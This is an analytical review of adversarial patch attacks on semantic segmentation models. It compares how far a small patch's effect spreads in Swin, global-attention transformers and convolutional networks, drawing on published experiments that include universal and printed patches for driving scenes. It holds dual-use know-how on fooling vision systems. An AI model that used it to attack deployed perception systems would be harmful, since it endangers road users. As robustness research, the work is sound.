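*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) restricts attention to windows because global attention requires too much computation at high resolution. Swin starts with tokens that each cover 4 by 4 pixels, so a 512-by-512 image gives 16,384 of them. Global attention would compare every query with every key, making 268 million comparisons per head in each layer. Windows of 7 by 7 tokens limit each query to 49 keys, which reduces the total to about 0.8 million.

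The network has four stages. Between stages, Swin joins each group of 2 by 2 neighbouring tokens into one, by concatenating their vectors and multiplying the result by a learned matrix. The window stays 7 tokens wide, so it covers twice as many pixels in each direction as in the stage before. A block is one attention layer followed by the small network that processes each token separately. For Swin-B, the base-sized version, and a 512-by-512 image, the dimensions are:

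| Stage | Token width | Grid of tokens | Blocks | Window width | Share of a window that a 1% patch can fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 pixels | 128 × 128 | 2 | 28 pixels | 100% |
| 2 | 8 pixels | 64 × 64 | 2 | 56 pixels | 84% |
| 3 | 16 pixels | 32 × 32 | 18 | 112 pixels | 21% |
| 4 | 32 pixels | 16 × 16 | 2 | 224 pixels | 5% |

A square patch covering 1% of this image is about 51 pixels wide. In stage 1 it is wider than a window, and in stage 3, where most of the computation happens, it can fill a fifth of a window. Under global attention with equal weights, every token would give the patch 1% of its attention. Windowed attention therefore exposes nearby tokens to the patch far more than global attention does, but it prevents distant tokens from attending to it.

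Capturing attention is also easier inside a window. A single key needs a score lead of only 3.87 over 48 equally scored competing keys to receive half the attention weight, compared with 6.93 among 1,024 tokens. But it can capture at most the 49 queries in its own window, so no single Swin layer allows attention capture across the whole image.

Swin's attention formula also has a term that the standard one lacks:

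$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V$$

B is a learned bias that depends only on the relative position of two tokens in the window, so the attacker can't change it by altering the image. It can make a key at a given offset harder or easier to attend to.

At this resolution, Swin comes closest to global attention in its last stage. If the patch lies inside one 224-pixel window, tokens in about 19% of the image can attend to it directly. If it sits where four full windows meet, tokens in up to 77% of the image can attend to at least part of it. But by then the features have already been through 22 blocks of windowed attention.

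### How influence crosses the image

If the windows never shifted, they would nest. Each 224-pixel window of stage 4 would consist of exactly four stage 3 windows, and merging would never carry information across its border. An adversarial patch inside one such window then could not affect the backbone's output outside that window.

To avoid this isolation, Liu and colleagues shift the windows by 3 tokens in every second block. In stage 3, a row has 32 tokens, numbered here from 0 to 31. If only token 0 has changed, the change can spread to token 6 in the first block, which has windows 0–6, 7–13 and so on. The second block has shifted windows 0–2, 3–9, 10–16 and so on. Tokens 3 to 6 now share a window with tokens 7 to 9, so the change can spread to token 9. It can reach token 13 in the third block, token 16 in the fourth and the end of the row in the ninth. The change can spread along the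 columns in the same way at the same time.

An actual patch already influences more than one token when stage 3 begins, because it covers several tokens and its influence spreads during the first two stages. By the same counting, a 1% patch in the corner of the image can influence every token after seven blocks of stage 3, and one in the centre can do so after three. Stage 3 of Swin-B has 18 blocks, so the patch can affect every position well before the backbone finishes, although no layer has global attention.

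(There is one place where a shortcut might have slipped in. To compute the shifted windows efficiently, Swin moves the token grid cyclically, so tokens from opposite edges of the image can end up in the same window. A mask stops them from attending to each other.)

A convolutional network's receptive field grows in the same way. Every two Swin blocks extend the affected region by 7 tokens on each side, while two 7-by-7 convolutions would extend it by 6. *Dilated Neighborhood Attention Transformer* (Hassani and Shi, 2022) therefore classes Swin's attention as local and says the receptive field of such models grows slowly, much as in convolutions.

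The counting gives only the limit of the patch's reach, and its effect may fade as it passes through many intermediate tokens. If each step passed on half of the effect, less than 1% would remain after seven steps. An attacker may be able to avoid this loss, because a token the patch has altered also has an altered key, which might capture attention in the next window. Capture could then spread from window to window. Swin's design permits this, but Yatsura and colleagues' demonstration doesn't show whether it happens.

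Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Swin-T, the smallest model, without the shifts. It reached 43.3% mIoU on ADE20K, compared with 46.1% for the normal version. They measured only its accuracy, but attacking both versions with the same patch would be a good way to test how much of the remote effect depends on the shifts.

### How much distant pixels matter to Swin

Measurements of the effective receptive field give some idea of how much the influence fades. For *FFNet* (2024), researchers enlarged 50 ImageNet pictures to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and measured how much each pixel contributed to the central point of a backbone's final feature map. They then looked for the smallest rectangle that contained a given share of the total contribution. The table gives its area as a percentage of the image:

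| Backbone | Operation between positions | Half of the contribution | 99% of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Windowed attention | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| DeiT-B | Global self-attention | 24.5% | 98.3% |

Swin is the most local of the three, even more so than ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The plots in *Building Vision Models upon Heat Conduction* (2024) partly support this, showing local receptive fields for ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin, and a global one for DeiT.

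In contrast, *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) reports that Swin has a wider effective receptive field than ViT and its close relatives. In its plots, a ViT token depends mainly on its own square of the image and only slightly on everything else. Part of the disagreement may come from image size. At the usual classification size of 224 by 224 pixels, stage 4 has only 7 by 7 tokens, so a single window covers the whole image and Swin's last two blocks use global attention. Swin should therefore look much less local on these images than on enlarged ones.

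As with convolutional networks, these receptive fields don't limit how far a strong patch's effect reaches. But they make it hard to treat Swin as a typical transformer with global attention, at least on the larger images used in segmentation.

### The second route, through the head

Everything so far concerns the backbone. The usual segmentation head for Swin is UPerNet. Xiao, Liu and colleagues originally built it for a convolutional ResNet in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018). To make up for the small effective receptive field of such backbones, they applied PSPNet's pyramid pooling module to the backbone's last feature map.

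With Swin, UPerNet pools the 16-by-16 grid from stage 4 and passes the result down to the finer feature maps from stages 3, 2 and 1. It then resizes all four levels to the same resolution and fuses them to predict the object labels. Every pixel's label can therefore depend on an average of the entire image, regardless of the backbone.

A 1% patch can have more weight in that average than its size implies, because the backbone spreads its influence beyond the tokens it covers before pooling. If attention in stage 4 alters all the tokens in one window, the patch affects 49 of the 256 tokens, or 19% of the average. Pooling can then pass the change on to the rest of the image. PSPNet's collapse under a universal patch covering 9% of the image suggests how serious the damage can be when enough of the average is corrupted.

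### Which Swin they attacked

Yatsura and colleagues don't state the window size or the head of the model in their demonstration. Their defence experiments list a Swin-B with a clean mIoU of 48.13% on ADE20K, and they took their models from mmsegmentation, a public collection of segmentation code. The model table in SwinTransformer's *Swin Transformer for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), the official code release, gives the same 48.13% for Swin-B with a UPerNet head, training crops of 512 by 512 pixels and windows of 7 tokens. This is very probably the same model, in which case the patch would have had both routes available.

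The name Swin-B alone does not specify the window size, since OpenI's *Swin Transformer* page lists pretrained Swin-B weights with windows of 7 and of 12 tokens. Even with 12 tokens, the stage 4 window would be 384 pixels wide, narrower than the 512-pixel image.

One version of Swin has a global attention layer, which Liu and colleagues added after the last stage in their strongest object detection system. They describe no such layer for segmentation.

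The demonstration is therefore not evidence for the claim about global attention, because the model almost certainly had none. It supports the weaker claim that a small patch can change distant labels in a network that passes information from window to window and pools it in the head. Nakka and Salzmann had already shown remote effects in convolutional models with image-wide context. The Swin example adds a modern backbone and a patch whose pixels can change by any amount, but it doesn't show whether the damage spread through the shifted windows or the pooling.

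The same defence experiments included PSPNet and BEiT-B, a transformer that has global attention because its architecture is nearly the same as ViT's. Attacking these two models and Swin on the same images would have tested the claim much more directly, although their heads might also differ. Using UPerNet would keep the head fixed, since it works with many backbones. Liu and colleagues report results for it with ResNet-101, DeiT-S and Swin, and Yuan and colleagues later kept the head fixed in patch attacks on Swin and DeiT.

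### Swin under attack in other tasks

ConvNeXt is the natural convolutional partner for Swin, because its designers kept Swin's overall architecture and replaced the attention with 7-by-7 convolutions. Mattei, Scherer and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Tiny Transformer-based Computer Vision Models*, used this pair to test patches that hide people from an object detector. Both detectors had the same Mask R-CNN design and differed only in the backbone, with 28 million parameters in each. The researchers optimised a patch against each detector for 120,000 steps and also tried a random pattern. The scores are average precision for the class "person":

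| Detector's backbone | No patch | Random pattern | Patch optimised on Swin | Patch optimised on ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 50.3% | 36.4% | 12.8% | 18.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 51.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 6.7% |

ConvNeXt does worse than Swin when each detector faces the patch made for it, which is the proper white-box comparison. ConvNeXt scores 6.7% and Swin 12.8%. The abstract makes the transformer look slightly weaker because it compares Swin's 12.8% with the 15.2% that ConvNeXt scores under Swin's patch. The order stays the same after allowing for the damage that any pattern does by covering part of a person. The optimised patch lowers ConvNeXt's score by 28 points more than the random patch does, and Swin's by 24 points more.

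This is a fairly clean test of input-dependent weighting at short range, and the weighting did not make the detector more vulnerable. It doesn't test remote effects, since the patches were on the people they were meant to hide. I would not read much into the exact size of the gap, because there was only one optimised patch per detector.

ConvNeXt's lower score could partly reflect a more successful search.

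Results on image classifiers are similar. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) designed a patch that is hard for people to see and tested it alongside older attacks on two convolutional networks and two sizes of Swin. The patches measured 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of a 224-by-224 image, and the goal was to make the model classify the image as a toaster. The table gives the success rates for their patch, the original patch of Brown and colleagues, a partly transparent patch called GDPA, and gradient descent that changes each colour value by at most 16/255.

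| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAP | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Original patch | 100% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| GDPA | 89.2% | 93.7% | 83.7% | 85.1% |
| Limited gradient descent | 96.5% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 70.5% |

Patches this large succeed almost every time, so the top two rows don't show which architecture is more robust. GDPA succeeds less often, and both Swin models resisted it better than both convolutional networks. Under limited gradient descent, Swin-B was by far the most robust model and Swin-T the least, so size or training seems to matter more than the type of layer. Swin's last two blocks have global attention on these images, yet Swin shows no consistent disadvantage. When Dutta and Zhang shrank their patch to 2% of the image, its success rate on Swin-B fell to 72.2%, but they report no matching figure for the convolutional networks.

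They also checked whether the patch became the most important part of the picture, using Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions that support a predicted class. The highlighting peaked outside the patch in 81.3% of the attacked images for Swin-B and 53.7% for ResNet-50. A peak at a random position would miss a patch of this size about 86% of the time, so the patch hardly attracted the peak in Swin-B, yet the attack succeeded on 99.4% of images. However, Grad-CAM doesn't measure attention weights, and a patch designed to be inconspicuous may work differently from an unrestricted one.

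## Measured vulnerability with no, local and global attention

Yuan and colleagues measured how far a patch's effect spreads over a label map, which tests on classifiers and detectors can't show. They ran the same attack on segmentation models with no attention, attention within local windows, and global attention. The attacker could impose hardly any chosen labels on the models without attention, but could relabel most of the image in a model with a DeiT backbone. This is the best evidence that self-attention makes patches more damaging, although the main score misses a good deal of damage and the models also differ in ways other than their attention.

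### The attack and its two targets

Most of the experiments use ADE20K and the 150-by-150-pixel patch in the lower right corner. The attacker has white-box access and computes a new patch for every image.

In a photograph of a bedroom that contains only wall, bed and floor, Permute might change the wall to sea, the bed to a bus and the floor to grass, so a perfect attack would produce a bus in the exact shape of the bed. Strip assigns random classes to horizontal bands of equal height regardless of these outlines, so the border between two bands may run through the middle of the bed.

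The default attack is Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). At each of its 400 steps, DAG considers only the pixels that the model still labels correctly, and changes the patch to make the correct class less probable and the target class more probable at those pixels. It ignores a pixel once the model mislabels it, even if the label is not the one the attacker wanted.

The table gives the target mIoU, which is higher when the attack is more successful. SeMask is Swin adapted to segmentation, and Segmenter is a segmentation model built on the plain ViT.

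| Head / backbone | Attention | Clean mIoU | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet / ConvNeXt | None | – | 5.86% | 4.67% |
| FCN / ResNet-101 | None | – | 7.01% | 7.05% |
| FPN / PoolFormer | None | – | 9.57% | 9.47% |
| UPerNet / Swin | Windowed | 47.56% | 20.81% | 16.52% |
| SeMask / Swin | Windowed | 49.35% | 29.25% | 26.11% |
| Nonlocal / ResNet-50 | Global | 42.06% | 40.42% | 38.66% |
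| SegFormer / MiT | Global | 48.25% | 49.32% | 40.01% |
| Segmenter / ViT | Global | 49.66% | 74.57% | 64.21% |
| UPerNet / DeiT | Global | 45.37% | 79.16% | 85.11% |

The scores of the three kinds of model don't overlap on either target. SeMask and Segmenter are almost equally accurate on clean images, but their Permute scores are 45 points apart, so clean accuracy can't explain the difference between windowed and global attention. Yuan and colleagues give no clean mIoU for the models without attention, so there is no way to check whether those models are similarly accurate.

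Some scores differ between the paper's tables. Segmenter's scores also appear as 70.41% and 60.53%, and those of UPerNet with Swin as 22.75% and 17.23%, but these differences are too small to matter. The Strip score for Nonlocal is 38.66% in one place and 28.66% in another, which looks like a misprint. If the lower figure is right, Nonlocal is barely worse than SeMask on that target.

### Three backbones with the same head

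The three models with the UPerNet head come closest to a controlled test. Their Permute scores are 5.86% for ConvNeXt, 20.81% for Swin and 79.16% for DeiT.

UPerNet pools features over the whole image, so each of these models has a path from the patch to every label. If that were all an attacker needed, ConvNeXt should do about as badly as DeiT, but it does far better. This counts against the simplest version of the context hypothesis. However, pooling sends much the same change to every position, which may be of little use for Permute but still cause many errors. PSPNet, which uses the same kind of pooling, collapsed under an untargeted patch from Nakka and Salzmann that was about as large as this one but placed at the centre of the image.

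ConvNeXt and Swin are the better-matched pair because they share a layout, so the 15-point gap between them is probably due mostly to attention. Mattei and colleagues found the opposite order in object detectors, but their patches didn't have to affect distant parts of the image.

The much larger gap between Swin and DeiT is harder to interpret. DeiT keeps a single grid of 16-pixel tokens throughout, and every layer mixes all of them. Swin and ConvNeXt also give UPerNet fine-grained features from early layers, which contain little information from distant parts of the image. Some of DeiT's weakness could therefore come from lacking these features rather than from global attention itself.

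The backbones also differ in their training, which can greatly affect patch attacks. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) attacked four classifiers that decide whether a picture contains a person. All were base-sized vision transformers with 16-pixel tokens and differed mainly in their pretraining. The patches succeeded 40.04% of the time on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 66.40% of the time on another ViT from Google. They succeeded 99.97% of the time on a model pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels (unrelated to the detector of the same name), and 65.17% of the time on its successor, DINOv3. This 60-point spread between models with nearly the same architecture is as large as the gap between Swin and DeiT. The two experiments use different tasks and scores, so this doesn't show that training explains that gap, but Yuan and colleagues'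 comparison doesn't rule it out.

### Receptive fields as the explanation

Yuan and colleagues explain their ranking by the effective receptive field. They averaged the gradient of the central output over 1,000 ADE20K images for three of the models. The field was fairly small for UPerNet with ConvNeXt, moderate for SeMask with Swin, and covered almost the whole image for Segmenter with ViT. (Their printed formula adds up the gradients of all the class probabilities. Since these always sum to 1, the result would be zero everywhere, so they presumably used the raw class scores.)

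Three models are too few to establish a relationship, especially when they have three different heads. The measurements in *FFNet* also gave a different order for the backbones alone, with ConvNeXt-B drawing on a wider area than Swin-B. If that is true here, the model with the backbone that draws on the smaller area was easier to attack, and the reason would have to be how Swin weighs its inputs. Yuan and colleagues treat a wide receptive field and attention as almost the same thing, although a network can have either one without the other.

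### PoolFormer and Nonlocal

PoolFormer's result is evidence that the vulnerability does not come from other parts of the transformer design, such as the way it cuts up the image or the small network that follows each attention layer. PoolFormer keeps the general layout of a transformer block but replaces the attention with an average over neighbouring positions. Its 9.57% on Permute is close to the results of the convolutional models.

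Nonlocal is the reverse case, a convolutional ResNet-50 with global attention on its output features. Its Permute score is 40.42%, compared with 7.01% for FCN on the deeper ResNet-101. Neither backbone contains attention, so this is fairly good evidence that adding global attention near the output is enough to make a convolutional network much easier to control with a patch in a corner.

Comparisons using PoolFormer and Nonlocal can't separate the effect of global reach from that of input-dependent weights, because both change together. Replacing attention with PoolFormer's local, fixed-weight average removes both, and Nonlocal adds both to a ResNet. Separating these effects would require a model with global reach and fixed weights, like MLP-Mixer among classifiers. PSPNet comes closest among segmentation models, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test it.

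### What a low target score can hide

Scores of 5% to 10% are about what one would expect if the patch had no effect outside its own pixels. Yuan and colleagues exclude those pixels from pixel accuracy, but don't mention doing so for target mIoU. They don't state the input image size, but they follow the settings of mmsegmentation, which usually trains on ADE20K crops of 512 by 512 pixels. The patch would cover 8.6% of an image that size, and 6.4% of a 512 by 683 image.

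Suppose the attacker controls every label under the patch and none outside it, and the Strip target has four equal bands. In a 512-by-512 image, the patch fills 29.3% of the bottom band, 5.0% of the band above it and none of the other two. The average across the bands is 8.6%, which equals the patch's share of the image and would be the same for any number of equal bands. Over a whole dataset the figure would be lower, because the model also correctly finds the target classes in other images, which enlarges the union. This rough calculation is not from the paper, but it means the scores of FCN, ConvNeXt and PoolFormer could come almost entirely from the area under the patch.

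That strengthens the case that attackers can't impose chosen labels on distant parts of the image in these models, but it doesn't show that the labels there were correct. In the bedroom, a patch that turned the whole wall into "sky" instead of the chosen "sea" would score zero for the wall, yet "sky" would meet DAG's objective because the label is already wrong.

Pixel accuracy outside the patch, which Yuan and colleagues report for four of the models, shows how much the target score can miss:

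| Head / backbone | Clean | Under Permute | Under Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet / Swin | 82.33% | 41.60% | 44.61% |
| SeMask / Swin | 82.96% | 34.53% | 36.42% |
| Nonlocal / ResNet-50 | 80.22% | 9.10% | 9.43% |
| SegFormer / MiT | 82.10% | 7.57% | 3.63% |

The attack halved the pixel accuracy of UPerNet with Swin, with every error outside the patch, although the model's Permute score of 20.81% suggests it is fairly robust. Nonlocal's target score is nine points below SegFormer's, but it is almost as badly damaged. Pixel accuracy still falls far more with global attention than with windowed attention. There is no row for FCN or ConvNeXt, so we can't say how many distant labels a network without attention loses.

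### Attacks that only need to cause errors

Yuan and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack on Cityscapes, with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in the lower right corner. Here the score is ordinary mIoU, so a lower figure means more damage:

| Head / backbone | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeMask / Swin | 79.10% | 37.81% | 48% |
| UPerNet / Swin | 78.91% | 35.62% | 45% |
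| Nonlocal / ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 25.49% | 33% |
| SegFormer / MiT | 78.56% | 23.62% | 30% |

Windowed attention is again less vulnerable, but the gap between models is much smaller than under Permute, and Swin loses over half its mIoU. This table also has no model without attention.

A table in the appendix gives pixel accuracies for the same four models. According to the caption, the attacks are targeted, but the table probably belongs to the untargeted experiment, because it has only one attack column and its clean accuracies of 96% to 97% fit Cityscapes and not ADE20K. If so, pixel accuracy fell only from 97.44% to 86.35% for SegFormer and from 96.34% to 87.67% for UPerNet with Swin, so most of each street scene would have kept its correct labels. The collapse in mIoU would come mainly from classes such as pedestrians and traffic signs, which fill few pixels but count as much as the road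 in mIoU. The models with global attention would be only one to three points worse in pixel accuracy than those with windowed attention.

The missing convolutional models appear in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, by Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026). They tested 14 Cityscapes models from seven families, and the only transformers were two sizes of SegFormer. The attacker could add noise inside a square at the centre of the image, but the attack was weaker than a true adversarial patch because each colour value could change by at most 16/255 or 32/255. They scored only the labels outside the square.

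A 100 by 100 pixel square reduced SegFormer's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.25 under the smaller limit and to 0.17 under the larger one. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone was much less affected. PSPNet's accuracy also fell sharply when the square grew to 200 by 200 pixels.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute SegFormer's losses to global attention and count PSPNet among the convolutional models that use attention mechanisms. But PSPNet's pyramid module takes averages with fixed weights, so its failure is better evidence for the context hypothesis. DeepLabV3 complicates both explanations, because it was among the more robust models even though it also has a branch that averages over the whole image.

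Their figures for SegFormer also need some care, because they combine three attacks, and no single attack did that much damage. They ran all three on the same square, directing each new attack at the pixels that the earlier ones had failed to change, and counted a pixel as wrong if any of the attacks had changed its label. They argue that a single search can't find every vulnerable pixel, since changes to the square that cause errors on the road may cause few on the cars. In one of their examples, an attack on all the classes had almost the same result as an attack on the road alone, probably because road pixels dominate the average.

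For SegFormer, a single attack with the 200-by-200 square and the 16/255 limit removed about 60% of the accuracy outside the square. After five attacks, the combined loss of accuracy was about 95%. The extra attacks added most for SegFormer and PSPNet. The combined figure is a fair estimate of how much of the image an attacker could affect with some pattern in that square, while the 60% is closer to the effect of one sticker.

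The ranking was reversed for natural damage, as Gu and colleagues had found for classifiers. When strong Gaussian noise covered half the image in randomly chosen blocks, the larger SegFormer kept an accuracy of 77.7% in the undamaged half, compared with 80.9% on clean images. PSPNet fell from 81.6% to 59.8% and DeepLabV3 with ResNet from 80.6% to 58.1%. SegFormer was therefore the best of these models at keeping random noise from spreading, even though it was the worst at containing noise designed by an attacker. This is hard to explain by reach alone, since a model that let everything spread would also have spread the random noise.

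Shekhar and colleagues compared SegFormer with six real-time convolutional models. They likewise report that damage stays near the patch in the convolutional models but spreads to distant regions in SegFormer. The relabelling experiments in *SwitchPatch*, where DeepLabV3 was the easiest model to fool, remain the main exception.

### Size, position and the choice of attack

Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the patch only for SegFormer. The shares in the table assume an image of 512 by 512 pixels:

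| Patch width | Share of the image | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 3.8% | 31.69% | 18.24% |
| 125 pixels | 6.0% | 40.96% | 29.88% |
| 150 pixels | 8.6% | 49.32% | 40.01% |
| 175 pixels | 11.7% | 55.55% | 48.92% |

Even the smallest patch has an effect far out of proportion to its area. But all of these patches are much larger than the 1% patch on Yatsura and colleagues' car window, and the scores fall quickly as the patch shrinks, so we can infer little from the table about a patch of that size. The steady rise in scores with patch size also suggests that one token that captures the attention of every query is not enough for the attack, since the smallest patch could easily hold one. Strip gains more from a larger patch than Permute does, perhaps because it has to give different labels to positions with similar content.

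The patch's position matters less. SegFormer's Permute score was between 46.59% and 49.32% with the patch in the four corners, and 52.39% with it at the centre. The Strip score rose from about 39–40% in the corners to 46.78% at the centre.

This test is missing for the models without attention, where position probably matters more, as it did for the convolutional classifier that Gu and colleagues tested. Yuan and colleagues placed the patch in a corner, which is close to the best case for convolutional models, so their main table may exaggerate the difference. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues placed it in the centre for most of their tests because that is the worst position for a standard convolutional network. SegFormer was still among the most vulnerable models there, so position can't account for the whole difference. When they moved the patch to the bottom left corner, SegFormer's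 losses hardly changed. PSPNet and one version of BiSeNet, another convolutional model, improved by only five or six points, which again suggests that both carry information over long distances.

The choice of attack could also affect the ranking. Yuan and colleagues tried ten attacks on three of the models, and the table shows seven of them, with Permute before Strip in each cell:

| Attack | SegFormer | UPerNet / DeiT | SeMask / Swin |
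|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 54.73% / 47.80% | 81.64% / 88.26% | 30.58% / 30.47% |
| DAG | 49.32% / 40.01% | 79.16% / 85.11% | 30.60% / 26.11% |
| Scene-specific patch attack | 39.96% / 28.45% | 44.15% / 37.80% | 22.74% / 20.53% |
| AutoAttack | 58.43% / 52.69% | 84.48% / 91.31% | 33.94% / 32.91% |
| Patch-Fool | 57.21% / 46.55% | 82.41% / 87.29% | 31.73% / 30.48% |
| Attention-Fool | 55.19% / 45.91% | 80.93% / 88.65% | 29.62% / 28.08% |
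| DAG with an attention term | 47.33% / 37.89% | 69.16% / 73.84% | 29.41% / 27.23% |

Attacks that ignore attention do as well as attacks that target it. Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool stay within 2.5 points of projected gradient descent, and the strongest attack on all three models is AutoAttack, which combines four general-purpose attacks and has no attention term. When Yuan and colleagues modified DAG to reward attention on the patch (last row), the attack on DeiT became 10 points weaker on Permute and 11 points weaker on Strip. They had to adapt Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool from classifiers, and a badly chosen weight for the attention term could explain some of these results.

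The order of the three models is the same under every attack in the table, which makes the comparison between windowed and global attention more convincing. The scores depend heavily on the loss. When many pixels don't yet have the target label, the scene-specific attack gives them more weight, and its Permute score on DeiT is 40 points below AutoAttack's. None of these tests includes a model without attention. FCN, ConvNeXt and PoolFormer were tested only with DAG, so a better attack might have raised their scores too.

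### Newer segmentation models

Researchers have attacked many newer segmentation models since 2025, but mostly with noise over the whole image, which doesn't need to spread. Segment Anything (SAM) outlines whatever object a user indicates with a prompt, such as a point or a box. It assigns no class labels, so Permute and Strip don't apply, and an attacker has to make the outline wrong instead. According to *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), attacks computed for one fixed prompt become much less effective when the prompt changes. Attacks on SAM also don't carry over directly to its successor, SAM2, which *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) attributes to SAM2's new architecture and to the difference between single images and video. Neither result shows whether a patch in one corner of an image would spoil an outline in another.

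DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, is a plain vision transformer with global attention that can serve as a backbone for segmentation. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), a white-box attack on its features reduced segmentation scores on ADE20K to between 2.8 and 4.7 out of 100, and the largest of the four models scored barely higher than the smallest. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares different targets for such an attack, with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value. Disturbing DINOv2's attention harmed segmentation more than disturbing its final features, while the reverse was true for some other tasks. This is consistent with the idea that segmentation depends on how attention moves information around the image, but an attacker who can alter every pixel can disturb attention in ways that a patch cannot.

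Mask2Former can seem robust because it is hard to attack. It predicts a set of masks with one class each, and its decoder restricts attention to the region of each predicted mask, which one might expect to limit the damage. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, it seemed slightly more robust than other models after 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but two attacks designed for segmentation could not run on it without substantial changes to its code. After 40 steps on ADE20K with perturbations limited to only 2/255, SegFormer kept 3.8% mIoU and Mask2Former 0.35%. The paper concludes that Mask2Former was "merely harder to attack".

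## Patches that must work on many images

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new patch for each image, which shows how badly a model can fail. But a sticker has to work on any picture a passing camera takes, and the attacker may not know which model will process that picture. These requirements weaken the attack. They also change how architectures compare. SegFormer lost nearly half its mIoU in one study but was the least affected of six models in another.

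### Optimising for an average

To find one patch δ for many images, an attacker maximises the average loss over a set of training images and over the conditions in which a camera might see the patch:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x,\delta)),\, y)\big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label map, f the model and L the loss. The function t pastes in the patch and applies random transformations, such as scaling or noise, drawn from a set T. Optimizing the patch over these transformations is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Each step averages the gradients from several images and transformations, so changes to the patch that help on one image and hurt on another cancel out.

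The choice of T determines what the patch can withstand. Shekhar and colleagues rescale, crop and flip the street scene, then paste the unaltered patch at the centre. They argue that the scene will vary in angle and lighting, while the attack should work in its standard form. But a camera would distort a printed patch too, so their patch is universal across images but not prepared for printing.

A universal patch could in principle use attention capture. If a layer's queries point in roughly the same direction whatever the image shows, a key that captures them in one image should also capture them in others. There is no particular reason to expect the patch to work on another model, whose queries and keys come from different learned projections.

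### Four convolutional models and a printed poster

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, provide an early convolutional baseline. They optimised patches on 250 Cityscapes images and tested them on the 500 validation images. Their EOT patches had to withstand noise, changes in size of up to 20% and small shifts around the centre. For comparison, they also optimised patches for one fixed position without any transformations. The table gives mIoU for the smallest and largest patches:

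| Model | 2.1% of image: random pattern | EOT | Fixed | 8.6% of image: random pattern | EOT | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| DDRNet | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| PSPNet | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A universal patch covering 2.1% of the image cut PSPNet's mIoU by almost half, and one covering 8.6% reduced it to nearly zero. PSPNet has no attention, so universal patches can severely damage a model that lacks it.

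However, these models include more than stacked convolutions. *BiSeNet* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that averages features over the whole image, and *PIDNet* (Xu, Xiong and Bhattacharyya, 2022) describes DDRNet's version of pyramid pooling. ICNet runs a PSPNet on a copy of the image reduced to a quarter of its width and height, then refines the result with lighter networks (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2017, *ICNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on High-Resolution Images*).

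Yet the smaller EOT patch lowered ICNet's mIoU by 0.12 and PSPNet's by 0.34. Shrinking the image may weaken the attack, because a patch of 150 by 300 pixels becomes only about 38 by 75 pixels in the copy that PSPNet receives, so the attacker has less detail to work with. But the patch still fills the same share of the picture, so this is only a possible explanation.

Nesti and colleagues then tested the patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, on virtual billboards measuring 3.75 by 7.5 metres. The fixed patches had done the most damage to Cityscapes images, but on the billboards they lowered mIoU by at most 0.02 compared with a random pattern. EOT patches lowered it by 0.01 to 0.10. Patches optimised for the exact geometry of each billboard lowered it slightly more, by 0.02 to 0.13.

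The real-world test used a patch for ICNet, printed as a poster of 1 by 2 metres. In the example shown, ICNet mislabelled a significant area around the poster, while a random poster had no such effect. Labels far from the poster stayed the same, and the attack weakened as the distance from the camera grew. The printed patch therefore had a mostly local effect. But ICNet had been one of the harder models to attack digitally, and there was no poster for PSPNet or for a transformer.

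### One patch for each of seven models

Shekhar and colleagues added a transformer to the comparison. They trained one patch (1.9% of the image) for each of seven models on the Cityscapes training images and tested it on the validation images. The table compares it with a random pattern of the same size:

| Model | mIoU with random pattern | mIoU with its own patch | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
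| ICNet | 0.656 | 0.620 | 95% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 91% |
| PIDNet-S | 0.865 | 0.779 | 90% |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.791 | 88% |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.732 | 85% |
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.449 | 55% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.684 | 0.299 | 44% |

SegFormer lost 0.363, but BiSeNetV2, which is convolutional, lost even more. The other five convolutional models lost between 0.035 and 0.130, so without BiSeNetV2 the table would look like strong support for the claim about self-attention.

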